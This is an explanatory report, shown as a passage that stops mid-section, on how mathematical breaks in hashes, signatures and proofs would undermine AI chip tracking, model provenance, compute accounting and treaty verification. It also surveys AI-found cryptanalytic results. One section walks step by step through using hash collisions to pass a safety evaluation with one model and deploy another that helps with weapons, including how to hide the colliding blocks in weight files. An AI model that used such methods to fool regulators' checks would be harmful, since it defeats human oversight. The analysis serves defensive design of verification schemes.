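# How mathematical breaks in cryptography would undermine AI governance and verification

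## Which AI governance schemes rest on cryptography, and what does each need from it?

AI governance covers the laws, agreements and technical measures that governments and other bodies use to limit how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Many of its rules concern facts that an outsider cannot see. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that data centres training permitted and forbidden models need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Developers guard that code and data as trade secrets, along with their models' weights (the numbers that a model acquires in training). Several proposals therefore use cryptography to let one party prove something about its chips or models to another without revealing those secrets.

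The literature calls the party that makes the claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Within a country, the prover is usually a company and the verifier a regulator; under a treaty, both may be states. The schemes depend on the prover being unable to do certain computations, such as working out a private key from the matching public key. Nobody has proved this for the algorithms in everyday use, and confidence in them comes from years of failed attacks. A mathematical break is a method that defeats such an algorithm or proof system itself. Reports from 2026 that AI systems had found cryptographic weaknesses have drawn new attention to the possibility of such breaks.

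### The cryptographic tools

A hash function H turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length, 256 bits in the case of the widely used SHA-256. Cryptographers distinguish three properties:

- Preimage resistance: given only the hash y of a randomly chosen input, no feasible computation finds an x with H(x) = y, except with negligible probability.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file x, no feasible computation finds a different file x′ with H(x′) = H(x), except with negligible probability.
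- Collision resistance: no feasible computation finds any two different files x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′), except with negligible probability.

"Negligible" here means that the probability shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the key or hash length k grows. An attacker looking for a collision may choose both files, which is easier than matching a file that someone else has fixed. Collisions always exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the example of SHA-256 on 257-bit inputs, some of which must collide, although knowing this does not reveal which ones.

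Designers often hash a large collection of records in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single value remains, the Merkle root. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, treats such a root as a commitment to the whole set, provided the hash function resists collisions.

A commitment is a short value that fixes a file or record now, so its owner can open it later and others can check it. It must be binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to two different contents, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the content before it is opened. A common construction publishes c = H(r, m), where H is a hash function, m is the content and r is a long random string. Two pairs (r, m) and (r′, m′) with the same hash would both be valid openings, so this construction is only as binding as H is collision-resistant.

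A digital signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The usual security requirement is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA), which means that an attacker who has the public key and can obtain signatures on messages of its choice still cannot feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message. Most signature schemes sign a hash of the message, so their security also depends on the hash function.

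A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that a model with secret weights passed an agreed test. Balan and colleagues list three requirements. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has at most a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The zero-knowledge property means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the statement's truth, which holds if a program without access to the secret could generate transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones. If soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, cryptographers call the system an argument instead of a proof. Most of the compact systems that researchers apply to AI are arguments, so they are vulnerable to a mathematical break. Many also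 use the Fiat-Shamir transform, which removes the need for a live verifier by replacing the verifier's random challenges with hash outputs.

Remote attestation is a signed report of a device's hardware and the software it runs. As the device starts, each stage of its built-in code hashes the next piece of software before running it, and the device combines these hashes into one value, the measurement. The verifier sends a fresh random number, the device signs it together with the measurement, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with a reference value for approved software. The scheme works only if nobody can feasibly get the verifier to accept a measurement that a genuine device did not make, or software other than the approved version. This requires an unforgeable signature, a sound hash function, and a root of trust (the key and code built into the device)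 that nobody has copied or altered. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip for AI, already has a root of trust with keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip.

### Security levels in bits

An algorithm offers k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^k basic operations. For an ideal hash function with n output bits, finding a preimage by trial and error takes about 2^n attempts, but finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), because q hashes form roughly q²/2 pairs and any pair may match. SHA-256 is therefore designed to provide 256 bits of security against preimage attacks and 128 bits against collision attacks.

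Shavit credits one H100 with 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. At that rate a single chip performs 2^64 operations in about five hours. Ten million such chips working together would need about a billion years for 2^128. (One hash evaluation takes many elementary operations, so a real attack would run more slowly than these figures suggest.)

A mathematical break lowers the exponent in the number of operations an attack needs, and its practical importance depends on how far the exponent falls. No cheater could use an attack that reduces an algorithm's security from 128 bits to 120, so it would matter only to specialists. If the attack reduces security to 64 bits, forgery is within the means of any company that trains large models.

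### Four uses

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five include reporting on the use of computing power. Four rely on verification mechanisms inside the chip, and four on cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Seven also provide for on-site inspectors, so few of the proposals rely on mathematics alone.

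**Chip tracking.** Regulators who want to limit large training runs need to know who owns the advanced chips and where they are. Shavit proposed a directory that follows each chip from the factory to its final owner, starting from the fewer than two dozen leading-edge factories that existed in 2023. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample. This could work with little cryptography, but remote reporting depends on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that answer queries from servers around the world. The response time limits how far away a chip can be, and a signature made with the chip's private key shows which chip answered. Anyone who can sign as that chip can make it appear to be somewhere else. Licensing schemes also rely on a regulator's signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI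 Compute* outlines a version in which a co-processor on the chip holds a signed certificate that the regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops if the certificate lapses.

**Model provenance** is the record of which data and code produced a model, and which model produced a given output. An open standard called C2PA already exists for images and other media. Software or a camera attaches a manifest stating the file's origin, ties the manifest to the file with a hash, and signs it. Some generative models automatically attach these manifests to mark their output as synthetic.

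Balan and colleagues extend the idea to the whole life of a model, from the raw dataset through data preparation, training, evaluation and use to the later removal of training data. At each stage, the developer would commit to the inputs and outputs and prove in zero knowledge that it had carried out the step between them honestly. A customer could then check that a company had answered a query with the model it had committed to rather than a cheaper one. In 2023, Shavit had dismissed cryptographic proofs as too inefficient for the largest training runs. Two years later, Balan and colleagues were more hopeful about proofs for single stages, but they knew of no implementation that covered all of them.

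In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal with certificates that the chips sign. A certificate would state that a model came from particular code and data. The verifier would trust it because remote attestation had shown which software controlled the chip.

**Compute accounting.** The prover has to account for what its chips did, leaving no room for a hidden training run. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) interrupts work at random moments, copies the portion of the model's weights in memory to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. The firmware either keeps the hash in memory that only it can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The owner keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order and intermediate versions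 of the weights, and gives the verifier hashes of it. At inspection, the owner loads the originals into a computing cluster that both sides trust. The originals must match the earlier hashes, and the cluster repeats selected stretches of training to check that the weights come out approximately the same.

Because a large training run occupies many chips, inspectors need to examine only a sample. Shavit estimates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations by an owner of 100,000 chips. This estimate relies on the assumption that a logged hash identifies only one set of weights.

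The rerun is less secure than the hash because it relies on heuristics. Shavit cites published attacks in which invented training histories passed an earlier protocol of the same kind. A developer might therefore get a false transcript accepted even if every hash function is secure.

A more recent paper, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), proposes moving the hashing out of the chip and placing taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes of the traffic, and the prover must store the traffic and produce it on demand. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random challenges expose at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so 3,200 challenges detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent of records with 96 per cent confidence. The design also needs random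 numbers that neither side controls. Each side commits to a value, both open their commitments, and the device combines the two values. A party that could open its commitment to more than one value could wait to see the other's value and then influence the result.

**Treaty verification.** An agreement between states would combine these methods and face the most capable cheaters. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that the declared uses of compute are accurate, that they comply with the rules, that known data centres have no undeclared uses, and that there are no hidden data centres. They describe six layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, external network taps, external sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The chip layer depends most on cryptography, while whistleblower testimony does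 not depend on it at all.

States may also want to test each other's models. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. They pair this with evidence that the tested model is the one actually in use. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lists on-chip mechanisms alongside cameras and inspectors, and requires owners to switch chips off wherever verification is inadequate.

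The table sets each use against the tool it needs and the property whose loss would do the most harm to the verifier.

| Use | Cryptographic tool | Critical property |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking: location reports | Signature with a key inside the chip | Unforgeability |
| Chip tracking: operating licences | Regulator's signature | Unforgeability |
| Model provenance: signed manifests | Hash of the file and signature on the manifest | Second-preimage and collision resistance; unforgeability |
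| Model provenance: proofs of training or use | Commitments to model and data; zero-knowledge proof | Binding; soundness |
| Compute accounting: weight snapshots and transcripts | Hashes, in some versions signed by the chip | Second-preimage and collision resistance; unforgeability |
| Compute accounting: network taps | Hashes of traffic; commitments for shared random numbers | Collision resistance; binding |
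| Treaty verification: approved software on chips | Remote attestation | Unforgeability; second-preimage and collision resistance |
| Treaty verification: confidential model tests | Attested execution environment or zero-knowledge proof | Unforgeability; soundness |

### The prover as attacker

Everyday cryptography mostly protects two cooperating parties, such as a bank and its customer, from an outsider. In verification, the party that may cheat is the prover, which owns and houses the chips, writes the code that runs on them and stores the records. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", one that breaks the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to evade a treaty.

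EUF-CMA protects against attackers who lack the private key, so a chip's key has to stay secret even from the chip's owner. That is an unusual requirement for equipment that sits in the owner's building. When a company signs a claim with its own key, the signature shows only that the company made the claim, which may be false.

Shavit writes that the logged weights are the only input that gives the logged hash. Other inputs with that hash exist, but nobody can find them, so the scheme depends on the search being hard. The search is easier when the developer controls more of what is hashed. A developer that writes its own training transcript can search for two versions with the same hash before it commits to either, so the verifier needs collision resistance. Firmware that takes a snapshot at a random moment gives the developer less freedom, and the task comes closer to finding a second preimage,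 which is a different input with the same hash as a given one.

Forgery also matters more than eavesdropping. If an outsider reads the traffic between prover and verifier, the prover may lose valuable secrets, but the verifier's conclusion about compliance is still correct. If the prover can forge a signature or prove a false statement, the verifier certifies compliance that never took place, because the forged evidence passes the same checks as honest evidence. Secrecy still matters because a developer that expected an inspection to expose its weights would have good reason to refuse one. Baker and colleagues observe that avoiding leaks of sensitive information was politically crucial in past arms control. Commitments therefore need the hiding property, and proofs need the zero-knowledge property, to protect the prover's secrets.

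### Mathematical breaks and other failures

If a chip signs reports of its location, someone could forge those reports in several ways, only one of which is a mathematical break. Discovering how to compute private keys from public keys would be a mathematical break, and it would let someone sign for every chip that uses the algorithm without touching any of them. If the verifier's software accepts malformed signatures because a programmer left out a check, that is an implementation bug, and the algorithm is as strong as before. An employee who copies a signing key from the manufacturer commits key theft, and an owner who opens a chip in a laboratory and reads out its key carries out a physical attack.

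Formal security analyses state such assumptions separately. *Proof of Execution* (2026), a scheme for checking the actions of AI agents, lists unforgeable signatures, collision-resistant hashes, and an uncompromised signing key as three assumptions. The scheme can fail if any one of them is false, even if the others hold.

The remedies differ as well. A vendor can patch faulty software, though Baker and colleagues warn that flaws in a chip's hardware, or in code permanently burned into it, usually cannot be corrected after manufacture. The parties can revoke a stolen key and issue another. After a mathematical break, a new key for the same algorithm is as weak as the old one, so the parties need a different algorithm. If the broken algorithm is a hash function, the hashes a chip logged before the switch still depend on it.

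Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but relies on inspectors finding the damage that most such attacks leave. The owner has to tamper with the chips it uses for the forbidden run, and inspectors need to find only one of them. Someone who can forge attestations using a mathematical break has no reason to open a chip, so inspectors would find intact hardware however many chips they sampled.

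## Have AI systems begun to find mathematical breaks?

By the start of December 2026, AI systems had found one clear mathematical break, in a digital signature scheme that was still a candidate for standardisation. Their other published results speed up attacks on weakened ciphers or on keys far larger than anyone uses, and none breaks an algorithm in everyday use.

The break came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries (collections of code that other programs use for encryption), but those came from programmers' mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. Anthropic's report *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes flaws that the same model found in the algorithms themselves.

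### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Its designers entered it in a competition for such schemes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in 2022. According to The Hacker News (2026), NIST advanced nine candidates to the third round in May 2026, and HAWK was the only one that used lattices.

A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The same lattice has many descriptions, some much easier to compute with than others. A lattice-based scheme typically publishes one that is hard to compute with and keeps an easy one as the private key. HAWK relies on the difficulty of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one given lattice into another.

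The attack uses a symmetry of HAWK's lattice called an automorphism, a transformation such as a rotation or reflection that maps the lattice onto itself. Every lattice has trivial automorphisms, such as reversing the sign of every coordinate. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a nontrivial one could use it in an attack, but they had not established whether one could be found efficiently for HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found one and used it to speed up the search for the private key. Anthropic says this halves the effective key size.

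HAWK's designers had published a deliberately small version, HAWK-256, as a target for attackers, and proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for real use. The expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 private key fell from about 2^64 to about 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that the attack code runs against this version in a few hours. The number of operations still grows exponentially with key size, and Anthropic considers the larger versions impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would have reduced HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction. They withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's report, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

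The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for model access. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible, a second found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they had a working attack. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the copies on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use for checks.

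The HAWK attack is the easiest of the published results to trust, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. Green points out that it contains no fundamentally new mathematics and extends tools that specialists already knew. Candidates have also failed late in such competitions before. In an earlier NIST process, researchers broke a scheme called SIKE in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack is new in that it required so little specialist labour, after two rounds of expert review over two years had missed it. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the scheme had at least succeeded in getting people to seriously test a new direction in lattice cryptography.

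### Seven-round AES and other weakened ciphers

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used symmetric cipher, meaning the sender and recipient share one secret key. AES scrambles each block of data by repeating an operation called a round. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a seven-round version.

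The attack is a meet-in-the-middle attack. The attacker stores a large table of intermediate results in advance, then works from the encrypted data towards the middle of the cipher and looks for a match in the table. In the best earlier version, the attacker had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look each one up. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further optimisations offset some of the extra work. Overall, the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures running time.

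A gain of that size lowers the exponent by eight to ten. The attack still needs about 2^89 operations, and the attacker must first persuade the key holder to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a billion years even at 10^15 blocks a second. The attack also covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and Anthropic claims no attack on the full cipher. Green calls the result a modest improvement on work from 2013. He adds that because nobody can run the attack, the speed-up is only theoretical and might disappear once all the details are accounted for.

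The AES work involved less human guidance than the attack on HAWK. At first the model answered that nobody could improve on existing attacks. An Anthropic researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for new ideas and not to switch to an easier cipher. The model found the fingerprint after three days and refined the attack within a few more. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

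Anthropic also described some preliminary results. One is an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. It needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs on a desktop computer in under an hour, whereas the best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work. Another practical attack recovers keys from Serpent when the cipher is reduced from 32 rounds to six. The model also improved attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, each by a factor of less than ten.

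To help others measure such abilities, Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that packages many ciphers as targets for language models. The July report introduces the benchmark but gives no scores. It claims that within one year language models went from failing on the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. The evidence for this claim is a set of individual successes, and the report does not give the number of ciphers the models attempted.

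### The lattice papers of November 2026

NIST published two lattice-based standards in 2024. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a shared secret key, and ML-DSA to make and check digital signatures. The security of both relies on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors (LWE). An attacker sees many linear equations in a set of secret numbers, with a small random error added to each equation, and has to recover the numbers. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but with the errors the best known methods take exponential time.

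The standards give these equations an algebraic structure to keep keys short and computation fast. The secret consists of k blocks of n numbers, and the algorithm multiplies each block as a polynomial. Cryptographers call k the rank, n the degree, and the resulting grids module lattices. Other schemes use lattices without this structure, which makes them slower but gives an attacker less to exploit.

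On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems, including some versions of LWE. Anthropic had shared the findings two weeks earlier with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group's 21 researchers, including Green and Dan Boneh of Stanford University, serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k) · log n), where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For fixed k, this is n^(O(log n)), a quasi-polynomial running time, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

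Anthropic calls the algorithm asymptotically faster than earlier ones, which means it is faster once n is large enough. It may still be much slower at every size anyone uses. The table compares two hypothetical algorithms, an old one that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one that takes n^(50 · log₂ n) steps.

| n | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 steps | 2^3,200 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^7,200 steps |
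| 65,536 | 2^32,768 steps | 2^12,800 steps |

The new algorithm overtakes the old one only when n passes about 20,000. By then both are hopeless in practice.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256. The review group adds that they reach higher security levels by raising k while n stays the same, whereas the new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives 2^1000 as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but the group's figure counts operations. Earlier attacks on the standards need vastly fewer operations, and even those attacks are far beyond practical reach.

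By its own account in The Block, Anthropic tried and failed to turn the algorithm into a practical threat to widely used schemes. It found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, while the main paper lowered its long-term confidence in structured ones. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the papers come with a version of the main claims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. That makes an error in the reasoning less likely, though Green cautions that experts still have to check whether a formal statement expresses the intended claim.

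The review group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but it considers how such improvements would affect the difficulty of breaking the actual standards an open question. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now. However, Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, thinks researchers should reassess the strength of the keys. NIST had made no statement when he wrote on 1 December. Justin Drake, a researcher on the cryptocurrency Ethereum, is more concerned. He agrees that the attack's constants are impractically large but wrote on X that large constants have tended to shrink.

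Other theoretical results from the same months are similarly far from practical use. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that a group including two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis would examine the proof. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

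Researchers have already begun to build on that result. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) presents faster attacks on structured LWE for ordinary computers, which ChatGPT derived. The derivation assumes a theorem from the OpenAI preprint and another from a preprint on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which underlies many of today's signatures. Smart explicitly does not claim a practical attack. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) concerns a problem closely related to LWE, and ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found its main result in conversation with the author in July. According to the paper, the algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of special quantum states, but the known conversion from LWE supplies only a polynomial number, so the algorithm cannot attack standard LWE without a way to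 close that gap.

### Factoring records and quantum computers

An RSA signature is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large number that is the product of two primes. Researchers factored an 829-bit number of this kind in 2020. Reports from autumn 2026 describe new records at 862 and 896 bits, but even if they are accurate, they do not by themselves show that anyone has found new mathematics. The best general method known, the number field sieve, needs about exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps to factor a number N. By that formula, an 896-bit number takes around seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and better software and more processors can make up that difference. A 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. A faster implementation reduces the time each step takes, whereas a mathematical break would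 reduce the number of steps by replacing the formula with one that grows more slowly.

Quantum computers offer a separate way to break cryptography. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time and also solves the problem behind elliptic-curve signatures, so only a large enough machine is missing. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that fewer than a million imperfect qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in under a week. In 2019, he and Martin Ekerå had estimated 20 million. In April, Quantum Computing Report (2026) described newer Google work on the elliptic-curve signature algorithm ECDSA as a breakthrough and pointed to further resource estimates from Oratomic. Breaking the older cryptographic algorithms would take a far smaller quantum computer than Anthropic's lattice attack requires, so the review group recommends continuing the move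 to post-quantum cryptography, for which US federal agencies already have deadlines.

### How fast is the pace of discovery changing?

Cryptographers largely agree about what the published attacks can do but disagree about what they imply for future attacks. Green is among those who see a change of pace. He reported measurable progress over five months on problems he gave AI models, and saw no sign of a limit. He expects the progress to be uneven. Symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy, so more machine reasoning may do little against them. Public-key algorithms, including digital signatures, depend on a handful of problems with a convenient mathematical structure, and he thinks too few people have studied even the old ones to rule out an undiscovered good attack.

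Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice cryptographer at MIT and a member of the review group, supports using AI to look for weaknesses but considers some of the public speculation overblown. He told NPR that the November attack would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth. The results so far support his view. After a week of nearly autonomous work on AES, the model had gained at most ten bits against a weakened version, and the one scheme that had to be withdrawn was new and had never been in use.

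The published record is a poor guide to the odds of a break in RSA or elliptic curves, because laboratories mostly publish their successes. If models have spent months on RSA without breaking it, that is evidence for its security, but the lack of a published break means little if nobody has seriously tried. Chris Peikert, another member of the review group, has asked laboratories to publish their failed attacks, as does the group's assessment. Anthropic's statement that it tried and failed to extend its lattice attack is useful for this reason, although it covers only one line of attack. The published record also omits weaknesses that laboratories have reported to the US government and kept from the public.

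Human checking currently slows work on the theoretical attacks. Green calls it the bottleneck, since models produce convincing but wrong results more easily than correct ones. But it would do little to slow a cheater with a practical attack on a signature scheme, because the cheater could test the attack by forging a signature and checking it against the public key.

AI systems have made it easier to find weaknesses in schemes that few experts have examined, and the HAWK result shows that the person directing the AI need not be a specialist. The evidence gives much less reason to expect AI to soon break the algorithms that have survived decades of attack.

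### Which results matter for AI verification?

The results differ in how close they come to the tools that AI verification needs.

| Target | Published gain | Role in AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Security roughly halved | None; never in service |
| AES-128, seven of ten rounds | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical | Full AES keeps data secret; it does not sign or prove anything |
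| ML-KEM | Asymptotic only, with a quantum computer | Could protect the secrecy of traffic between prover and verifier |
| ML-DSA | Asymptotic only, with a quantum computer | Could sign chip reports, manifests and attestations |
| Poseidon | Less than 10 times faster | Hashing inside some zero-knowledge proof systems |
| SHA-1 | Less than 10 times faster | Already unsafe against collisions, so new designs should avoid it |

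Even a full break of AES would mainly expose the prover's secrets, such as model weights that a chip keeps encrypted in memory.

The lattice papers matter more for verification systems that governments have yet to build. Ryan has seen ML-DSA used less often than ML-KEM, but some systems already sign software and certificates with it. A chip that has to sign trustworthy reports for ten or twenty years needs an algorithm that resists quantum computers, and ML-DSA is an obvious choice. Doubts about structured lattices are therefore relevant to the choice of signature algorithm for such chips, even though the present attack cannot forge signatures.

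Poseidon comes closest to a tool that compliance proofs could use today. Its designers built it to need few arithmetic steps inside a zero-knowledge proof, and some proof systems use it to construct Merkle trees. Improving an attack by less than tenfold removes at most 3.3 bits of security, far too little to help a cheater. But Poseidon is much younger than SHA-256 and has a cleaner algebraic structure, so it lacks some of the messiness that Green says protects symmetric designs. Anthropic's July report contains no attack on SHA-256, which is more commonly used to fingerprint files and model weights.

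## What could a developer falsify if a hash function broke?

A developer able to find collisions in SHA-256 could give a verifier one hash and keep two files that match it. It could later show whichever file suited the verifier's question. How much this would help a cheater depends mainly on who wrote the file and what the verifier checks besides the hash.

### How hashes fix weights, logs and training transcripts

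A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up two terabytes, while its SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. In Balan and colleagues' scheme, a regulator could ask the developer to open its published commitment to a model. An evaluator can compare hashes, without seeing the weights, to confirm that the tested model is also the deployed one, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

A log of chip use records which job ran on which chips and for how long. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres use such a log to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. The owner can make the log hard to rewrite unnoticed by chaining its entries with a hash function H. Each new value is h_t = H(h_(t−1), e_t), where e_t is the latest entry and h_(t−1) is the previous value. If the owner sends the latest value to the verifier every evening, a later change to an old entry would change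 all the values after it, so they would no longer match the verifier's copies.

To make a training transcript, the developer can divide the run into segments. For each segment, it hashes the settings, the data, and the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from the start and end.

A large run can produce millions of such records, and a Merkle tree reduces them to one hash. With four records x₁ to x₄, the calculation is:

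- h₁ = H(x₁), h₂ = H(x₂), h₃ = H(x₃), h₄ = H(x₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The developer sends the verifier only the root. To open x₃ later, the developer sends x₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to what the developer must send. A two-terabyte weight file cut into pieces of one mebibyte has about two million pieces, and opening one piece requires sending 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, along with the piece itself.

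If a developer could open the third position to two different records under the same root, computing the root from each record would start with different inputs and end at the same value. At some level, two different inputs must then have the same hash, which is a collision in H. Cheating in this way is therefore at least as hard as finding a collision. One collision is also enough, because a developer with two versions of x₃ that have the same hash can swap them without changing the root or any other record. The same is true of an entry in a chained log.

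### Swapping a model after its evaluation

Suppose a developer may deploy a model only after it has passed a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The developer has trained version A, which refuses to help with weapons, and version B, which does not refuse. With a practical collision attack, it could proceed as follows:

1. It adds a short stretch of computed filler to each file, so that both have the same hash c.
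2. It sends c to the regulator as its commitment.
3. It loads A into the test environment, which hashes the file and gets c. A passes, and the regulator certifies the model with hash c.
4. It deploys B. An inspector who hashes the deployed file also gets c and finds it on the list of certified models.

A zero-knowledge proof that B's answers came from the committed model would also pass, because B is a valid opening of c. The regulator could catch the swap by rerunning the test questions on the deployed model. It could also compare the two files directly, but only if it had kept A, and developers are reluctant to leave their weights with anyone. Publishing hashes from two unrelated functions would make step 1 harder.

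How easily the developer can carry out step 1 depends on the type of collision. MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 process a file in 64-byte blocks. They mix each block into an internal state, and the final state is the hash. In an ordinary collision, the two files begin identically and then differ in a few blocks, after which their internal states match again. The attacker can then add any ending, as long as it is the same in both files. The attacker has little control over the differing blocks, which look random.

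A chosen-prefix collision takes more computation but is more useful. The attacker chooses two different beginnings and computes blocks to append to each until the hash function's two internal states match. Versions A and B can serve as the two beginnings.

Ordinary collisions can also produce convincing forgeries. In 2017, researchers at CWI in Amsterdam and at Google published two PDF files that had the same SHA-1 hash but displayed different pictures. Each file contained both pictures, and the few bytes that differed between the files determined which one appeared. A model file with spare weights or loading instructions might allow a similar trick.

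Colliding blocks are easier to hide in a weight file than in a contract, because the last digits of a model's weights already look random and small changes to them rarely affect its behaviour. A cheater who needs many versions of one model can also reorder the neurons within a layer, along with their connections. This changes the file but not the result of the computation, apart from rounding. A layer of only 35 neurons can be ordered in more than 2^128 ways.

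The commitment H(r, m) puts the random string r before the content m. If a design instead used H(m, r) and let the developer choose an r of several hundred bytes, the developer could put the colliding blocks in r without changing either weight file.

### Replacing a file that was honest when hashed

A developer that honestly committed to A last year and now wants to deploy B has a much harder task. It must find a version of B with the same hash as A, which is called a second preimage. It would also need a second preimage to replace a file that someone else wrote, such as a public dataset.

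Trial and error against SHA-256 would take about 2^256 attempts. John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005 that functions with the block structure described above are weaker on very long files. For a two-terabyte file, their method would need about 2^222 steps, which is still far too many to be practical.

Preimage attacks can remain impractical even after collisions become easy to find. An ordinary computer can find MD5 collisions in under a second, but the preimage attack that Yu Sasaki and Kazumaro Aoki published on the full function in 2009 needs about 2^123 steps, and nobody has since published a practical one. Hashes that honest parties recorded before a collision attack existed therefore remain good evidence. Hashes are poor evidence if the developer already had a collision attack in private, as the makers of the Flame malware did with MD5.

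### Two histories of one training run

In compute accounting, a developer can lie without a hash collision by writing a false transcript and committing to it. The commitment is meant to stop the developer from changing the transcript after learning which segments the inspector will examine. With collisions, the developer could prepare a true and a false version of some records and decide later which to show.

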